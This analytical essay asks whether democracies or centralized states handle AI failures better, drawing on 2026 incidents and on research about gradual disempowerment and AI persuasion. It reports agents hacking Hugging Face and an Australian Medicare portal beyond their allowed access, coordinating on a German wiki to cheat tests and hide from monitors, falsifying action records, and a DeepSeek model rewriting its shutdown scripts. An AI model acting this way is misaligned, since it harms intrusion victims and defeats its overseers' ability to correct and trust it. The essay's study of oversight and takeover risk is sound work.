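Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI now expects those who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff who are unsure about an alert should pause the test. In June, the test continued despite such doubt.

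### A German wiki and government websites

In late August, outside researchers searching the internet for unauthorized AI activity found another message board. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had used the largely dormant site for about two months to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent helped the others carry on elsewhere.

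OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. The edits had stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site, so the company had probably known for some time. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

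Within hours, an independent researcher in Germany had his own AI agent look for similar traces on other sites. He belongs to a group of volunteers who have since linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These include a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008. Reuters later contacted the owners of several of these obscure sites, and none replied.

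On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company found the agents had accessed only public information.

The same day, the AI research lab Transluce revealed a crude, failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) traces the attempt to June 17, when agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. The agents were probably trying to answer a test question about school counselors and harassment, and had no hacking task.

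The Australian case was more serious. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed non-public data, The Information reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. It did not reach individuals' medical records.

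OpenAI learned of the suspected breach in mid-August but did not notify the agency until September 10, and then only by an email to a general inbox. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company wanted to investigate first so it could give a full account. Albanese made the breach public on September 23. The government may have caused some of the later delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

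### Other developers and a state-run test

Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organizations, which it did not name. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September the company had reported four cases, all involving Claude models that reached the internet from test environments. Meta also disclosed an incident during testing.

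The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar failure. It was testing models with open internet access when some of its agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It then examined 122 test runs and found 19 such cases in 10 of them. State control did not prevent the failure. The institute responded much faster than OpenAI had, but its task was easier because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

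### Who noticed, and how soon

| Where the agents went | Who noticed | Time until the public knew | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The company itself | About 5 days, and 10 for OpenAI's role | Stolen credentials, internal data and code |
| DseWiki | Moderators, then outside researchers | More than two months | Thousands of unwanted edits |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, about two months later | 97 days | Access to non-public data |
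| US Department of Education | Transluce, about three months later | 100 days | None found |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim noticed it and chose to disclose it. Hugging Face is an AI company, and its security system uses language models to pick out suspicious events. An ordinary government agency or hobby website is less likely to notice an attack, so societies can't rely on independent victims to raise the alarm quickly.

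The outside researchers were also lucky that the agents left clues to their origin. About half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, and more than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education contained a tag beginning with "oai". An AI that was trying to hide its origin would not have left such clues. Even with them, Cable and colleagues could not confidently attribute some hacking attempts on Canada's national archive to OpenAI.

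The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not people, so a misaligned AI that deliberately hid from its developer would probably be harder to catch.

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Such agents would therefore probably misbehave less often in ordinary use than the incidents suggest.

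### How independent the investigations were

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the text.

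A more serious limitation was that OpenAI asked the independent researchers to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out most of the missed warnings, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own response. The researchers examined what the agents did, but the public depends largely on OpenAI to know how its staff reacted. The company admitted embarrassing mistakes, which makes those parts of its account believable, but outsiders can't tell what it omitted.

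David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyze their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

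Transluce and the researchers who found the wiki worked from public web pages and archives, so they did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate or to publish what they found. But they could not see the agents' reasoning or anything that happened on OpenAI's own network. A misaligned AI that sabotaged research inside a company might leave no public trace.

### How OpenAI and governments responded

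After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of its upcoming models and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring of all such training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users.

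The race models suggest that a company would be reluctant to accept such delays alone. By then, however, the danger was widely known, and OpenAI had its reputation to repair. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. If that is right, publicity led the company to act when warnings from its own staff had not.

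No US law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when.

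Public officials demanded answers from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter in September criticizing the company's failure to contain its agents. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

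The White House's main response was the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. It has four layers: the staff who run the internal controls, the team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The six companies that signed also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. No one can enforce it, although it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law.

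A board committee that received reports directly from several teams might have connected what OpenAI's staff saw in May with what they repaired in July. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell its victims or the public about an incident, so the accord would have done little to shorten Australia's three-month wait.

### Why a shorter list elsewhere proves little

All these incidents involved American companies or a British agency, but that does not show that AI is safer in autocracies. American companies have the most capable agents and run very large numbers of them, so they would probably have the most incidents under any political system. Their failures are also more likely to become public, because victims, journalists and researchers can publish what they find without the government's permission.

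Suppose that 20 incidents occur in one country and 60% become public, while 40 occur in another and 5% become public. The public would know of 12 incidents in the first country and two in the second. The first would look six times as accident-prone, even though the second had twice as many incidents. (These numbers are invented.)

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's list of incidents may be longer than Anthropic's partly because its agents signed their work and volunteers searched for them. A company that reports few incidents may have careful staff, weak agents or poor monitoring.

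Testing different countries' models under the same conditions would be a fairer comparison. In Concordia AI's test, a DeepSeek model rewrote its shutdown scripts. This suggests that Chinese models can misbehave too, but one test is weak evidence of how often they do.

### Learning about a failure and acting on it

The incidents moderately support the view that pluralistic societies are better at learning about AI failures. Hugging Face did not answer to OpenAI and could announce an attack before anyone knew who was responsible. The people who uncovered the wiki could take their findings to Reuters, and Australia's prime minister could embarrass a foreign company. In a centralized state project, the developer, the victim and the investigators might all answer to the same leader, who could keep an incident secret.

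However, outsiders mostly learned about the incidents weeks or months after they happened. That may be soon enough to correct a gradual loss of control, but not to stop a sudden takeover.

Pluralism helped less with acting on what people knew. Before the attack, only OpenAI's employees had the information and authority to stop the tests, so a free press and independent courts could not step in. The employees worked in an ordinary hierarchy, and either their warnings did not reach the right people or the people who received them decided to continue.

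Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own servers without knowing where it came from. Meanwhile, the same agents spent six days breaking into OpenAI's network, where Hugging Face could not reach them. Independent organizations can therefore contain an attack on their own systems, but somebody still has to persuade or force the developer to shut down its source.

An autocrat might be able to do that faster, since he could order every developer to stop its tests within hours. But he would first have to hear about the danger, and staff who had dismissed an early warning would have good reason not to tell him.

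## Whether elections, courts and a free press would prevent a takeover

Harari expects legislatures, courts and the press to obstruct an AI that tries to take power in a democracy. They could refuse it something it needs, or notice what it is doing and stop it. Refusing is easier, since it only requires an institution to do nothing, but it works only if the AI needs that institution's consent.

### Which institutions an AI could bypass

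A legislature could vote down a new law that an AI wanted, but the AI might not need a vote to get money or computers.

| Institution | What an AI might need from it | How an AI might manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | New laws or public money | Act under existing laws, or through private companies |
| Courts | Enforcement of contracts and property rights | Finish before a judge hears the case |
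| Press | Favorable coverage, or silence | Talk to people directly through chatbots |
| Banks | Accounts and large payments | Use cryptocurrency, or accounts in the name of a person or company |
| Army and police | Obedience, or at least inaction | Take over automated weapons, or disrupt communications |
| Data centers and power companies | Computers and electricity | Spread copies over many countries |

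In a sudden takeover, soldiers and technicians would probably matter more than legislators. An AI needs computers and electricity to run, and people can physically cut these off if they know where the computers are.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For most of these risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, which roughly match the routes an AI could use to bypass elected bodies. They also placed both competition among developers and the centralization of power in the five most severe risks, so their answers don't clearly support either side of the argument about pluralism. The experts gave opinions about AI risks in general, not about takeover in particular.

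Elections are too infrequent to be relied on to stop a fast takeover. The United States elects a new House of Representatives every two years. If four weeks passed between the first visible sign of a takeover and the last chance to stop it, the chance of an election falling within that time would be only about 4%. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but someone has to bring a case and someone has to carry out the order. Newspapers can publish within hours, but they have no power to shut down an AI system.

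Checks and balances also slow a government down, including when it needs to respond to an AI. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 40% chance of acting in time. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the chance of a shutdown is 78%. If all three have to agree, it is 6%. Dispersed institutions are therefore a strong defense against a sudden takeover only if several of them can act alone. Giving many bodies that power would also cause more false alarms.

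The executive branch would probably have to respond first in both democracies and autocracies. A democracy has a clearer advantage if the AI already controls the head of government. Judges, state governors and generals could then have legal grounds to refuse the leader's orders, while a dictator's subordinates would have to commit treason to do the same.

### How people could lose influence gradually

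A slow takeover might not require an AI to defeat any of these institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how elections and courts could continue while people's choices had less and less effect. No AI system would have to plan this, and each one could be doing what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A more important reason, they think, is that none of these systems has ever been able to function without people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society in which it wasn't true.

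In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, wages would no longer support that spending.

Competition would push companies to replace people in the wider economy, as it already does inside AI companies. Employers pay taxes on human workers and have to follow labor laws that don't apply to AI. People may also stop training for occupations they expect machines to take over, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might get little warning.

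Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, ideas could spread without benefiting any human community.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

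States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states" get most of their income from sources such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. If AI companies' profits became the main source of taxes, other states could come to resemble rentier states. AI could also replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and help the police break up protests before they grew. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to find out what their rights were.

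Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. As an example with invented figures, suppose people direct 90% of spending and AI systems 10%, and the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%. After 20 years, people would have 81% more to spend but would direct only about 8% of all spending. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford what they need to live.

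### How losses in one area speed up losses in others

Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which may win them policies that make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. The government could also regulate AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, but this would give officials power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but it would make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

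Kulveit and colleagues give the same answer to the objection that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. Each can influence the others, but nothing ensures that the influence is good for people. A healthy state can restrain a harmful industry, but it can also be corrupted by one.

### Other objections

Critics might also say that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country or company that held back would fall behind, and that the economy could look healthy throughout. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that AI could make it harder for people to judge the change by distorting their view of reality or leading them to value judgments that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, these judgments could shape a growing share of important work.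 These replies show that resistance would be difficult, but they don't establish that it would fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the AI companies might not keep people in charge. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, since aristocrats as a class could still feed themselves after losing political power.

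*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This seems to be a weakness. Mass unemployment or a breakdown of public services could cause a political crisis that halts investment in AI, and people might use the pause to regain control. But a crisis could also lead a frightened government to rely on AI even more.

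Kulveit and colleagues attribute the process mainly to competition and other ordinary incentives, which suggests that a country with a single AI system might be safer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that one system could produce the same result without competition. Even an AI whose only goal was people's welfare might find their power to overrule it an obstacle and leave them with only formal authority. This argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a dictator who avoided market competition could still become a figurehead.

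### Whether democracies have more to lose

People in democracies have more influence, so they could lose more of it. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed explanations of why democracies arose and lasted. He concluded that the automation of labor and rising inequality threaten democracies most. Automated armies and easier repression add to the danger and help autocrats disproportionately. In his view, these changes erode the strengths that used to help democracies outperform dictatorships.

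People in an autocracy have less protection once the state no longer needs them. They can't vote a dictator out, so his need for workers, soldiers and officials is much of what restrains him. Citizens of a democracy would still have votes and legal rights after losing their economic importance.

Democratic rights can survive long after the conditions that produced them have changed. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one even though its government earns a great deal from it. This is only mildly reassuring, because Norway still needs human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But the example suggests that people in democracies would lose their influence more slowly, giving them more time to respond.

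### What experiments show about AI and voters

Elections protect people less if AI can change how they vote. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of this.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved them by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained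 a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a government could not prevent AI persuasion just by regulating the leading companies.

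In the *Nature* study of real elections, more than 2,000 Americans spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, also reports effects on how people said they would vote. The share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. In Canada's 2025 election, a chatbot raised support for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts. About a third of the study's persuasive effects lasted more than a month, according to a summary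 of the paper.

These effects would rarely decide an election by themselves. If a chatbot had the American conversation with one voter in ten, and the effect lasted until election day, Harris's share of the vote would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. A chatbot supporting Trump could offset much of that gain.

Newer models can outperform expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

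Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI would therefore probably have to keep talking to people to maintain its influence. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, which makes this easier.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The AI mostly mobilized people who already supported the cause, and the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

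### How far this is from an AI with its own aims

In all these experiments, researchers chose the AI's goal, found people for it to talk to and paid them to take part. In the *Nature* study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). An AI pursuing its own aims would have to find an audience, hold its attention and probably hide its purpose for months. People might also stop trusting it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

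Competition between AI systems should help democracies, because voters can hear the other side. An autocratic government could allow only one chatbot. But democracies would lose some of this advantage if all parties used models from the same few companies. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warns that a company could influence both sides by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A misaligned model that both sides used could perhaps do the same.

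An AI might also have more to gain from persuading a few powerful people than from persuading millions of voters. The debating study mentions the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Moving someone ten points on one policy question is very different from controlling their decisions, so average effects on strangers don't show how reliably an AI could influence its auditors, or how easily it could control a dictator who consulted it every day.

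### The AI industry's political spending

AI companies and their investors can weaken oversight lawfully by helping to elect politicians who oppose it. In the United States they do this partly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

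AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

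The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry then became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which he attributes to public anger about data centers and the threat to jobs. Two groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network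 supported in close races also lost.

This is evidence that AI money can't easily buy elections, at least while voters are paying attention. But election results don't show how many politicians quietly dropped an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. Voters also can't react to spending they don't know about. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

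The donors were people pursuing their own interests, so this was not a step in an AI takeover. It does show one of the links Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which economic power becomes political power without anyone breaking into anything. A court would have no reason to stop a legislature from lawfully repealing a safety rule. In 2026, the money came from both sides of the argument, but this may not continue.

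### What people would need to keep control of

The best argument for pluralism is that pluralistic societies can correct their mistakes. Voters can replace a leader who relies on a bad AI system, and courts can protect people who criticize it. In an autocracy, people who saw the problem might be too frightened to mention it, and the ruler might stay in office for decades.

Voters have shown that they can resist the AI industry. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the midterms. But a gradual transfer of decisions to AI would be much harder to put on a ballot than a data center, which is a large building that people can see.

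Correction also depends on people being able to enforce their decisions. If voters elected a new government but the army, police and tax office took instructions from AI systems that ignored it, the election would change nothing. People would need to keep control of counting votes and transferring power, and courts would need enough human officers and officials to carry out their orders. Engineers would need to be able to shut down important AI systems even if those systems tried to stop them.

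Critics need some independence too. Reporters can't investigate an AI if it controls all the records they rely on, and people may not speak out if the government or an AI company can cut off their income. Payments that officials could cancel would protect critics less than wages from one of many employers or property they own.

Keeping a human in each of these jobs would not be enough if the person had to ask an AI what to do. A judge, for example, has to understand the law well enough to disagree with the AI's interpretation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI output to be understandable to people, and tracking warning signs such as the complexity of new laws and the share of major business decisions that AI makes. They also suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests, although a misaligned delegate would make matters worse.

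Other proposals would have governments limit AI more directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They also warn that, without international coordination, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

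## How national security pressure moves democracies towards centralized AI projects

Voters, judges and reporters can correct only the mistakes they know about, and governments keep military technology secret. If an AI system can break codes or plan attacks, even an elected government has strong reasons to hide it and to take charge of the company that built it. A country that starts with many independent developers could therefore end up with one state-run project.

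### From a secret to a state project

The process begins when a company finds that its AI can do something of military value, such as breaking the encryption on a rival country's messages. The government wants to use this ability and deny it to others, so it asks the company not to publish. It then requires security clearances to control who knows the secret. Next, it wants a say in which models the company releases, since a public model might give anyone the same ability. By then the company depends on officials' approval, and the government can go on to choose what the company researches, pay for most of the work, or buy the company.

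These steps also tend to reduce the number of developers. Clearances exclude many foreign staff, and a small company may not be able to afford guarded buildings and a security department. If this continues until only one centralized project is left, the country has the single point of failure that Harari sees in dictatorships. If an AI misled the project's director, there would be no rival domestic developer to expose it.

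A strong tendency at each step doesn't make the last step likely, though. Suppose a company has agreed to keep a discovery secret, and that clearances, control over release, direction of research and state ownership each have a 70% chance of following from the step before. The chance of getting all the way to state ownership is only 24%. (The 70% is invented.)

### How far the United States has gone

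National security pressure on AI projects in the United States has taken three forms. Some of it is talk, meaning proposals that bind nobody. Some is influence, which changes what companies do, or gives them a reason to change, without a binding order. The rest is control, where the government imposes its decision.

| Date | Step | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A congressional commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" | Talk |
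| November 2025 | President Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Influence |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic's models from its systems | Control, over its own purchases |
| June 2026 | Trump suggests that the government take stakes in AI companies | Talk |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Control |
| October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Influence |
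| By December 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews unreleased models | Influence, perhaps control |
| By December 2026 | Companies reportedly pause cryptography research at the NSA's request | Influence |

A commission that advises Congress on China wanted a Manhattan Project-style program to race to build artificial general intelligence (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Trump's order for the Genesis Mission also invoked the Manhattan Project. It told the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The platform gives companies a reason to work with the state but leaves the strongest models in private hands.

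According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Trump said on June 5 that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, echoing an argument Senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier. Such stakes could do a lot to centralize AI development if they came with votes on the board, but would do little if they brought only a share of the profits. A week later, the Commerce Department's order showed that the government could take a model out of use without owning any of the company.

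The Super Intelligence Force, a new body that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, coordinates federal AI policy and consults companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief matters more than the body's formal role, because Clayton also oversees the NSA, the country's code-breaking agency.

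VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Whether it amounts to control depends on whether a company could have released its model anyway.

### The pause in cryptography research

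In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei writes that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

All three companies then paused this research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic's work has reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company complied. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026).

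The NSA is considering rules that closely match the steps towards a state AI project. People in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

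The government also helped decide what the public learned. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials on "what to disclose and when", and the White House promoted their statement alongside one from Clayton. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, this coordination followed a week of mixed messages that had left even security experts unsure how serious the danger was.

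Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If the same gap applies to cryptography and Chinese developers kept working, the pause cut the American lead by about two-thirds.

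Although misaligned AI was not the NSA's main concern, an escaped AI that could break encryption would be much harder to contain, which is a good safety reason to keep this ability out of commercial models. The NSA is also a capable outside inspector, and VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. Several companies with one strong inspector might well be safer than either unregulated companies or a single project. But because the reviews are secret, the public can't tell whether the NSA tests models for hidden goals or only for dangerous abilities.

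### What holds the process back

The US government still leaves most of the responsibility with the companies. They largely police themselves under the voluntary White House Accord, and the leading American developers remain privately owned competitors. The government also failed in a similar effort in the 1990s, when it tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

Taking over AI development would raise legal problems too. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government might use this power to reserve the computers needed for the largest training runs. That would effectively ban such runs outside a government project without nationalizing any company. It is unclear whether the president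 could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

Companies can also argue with the government in public. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the government's call to replace vulnerable encryption, but they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

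A dispute that began in early 2026 is the best test so far of whether an AI company can refuse the US government. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the next events from a court opinion:

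- On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that Claude was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

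On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

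On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

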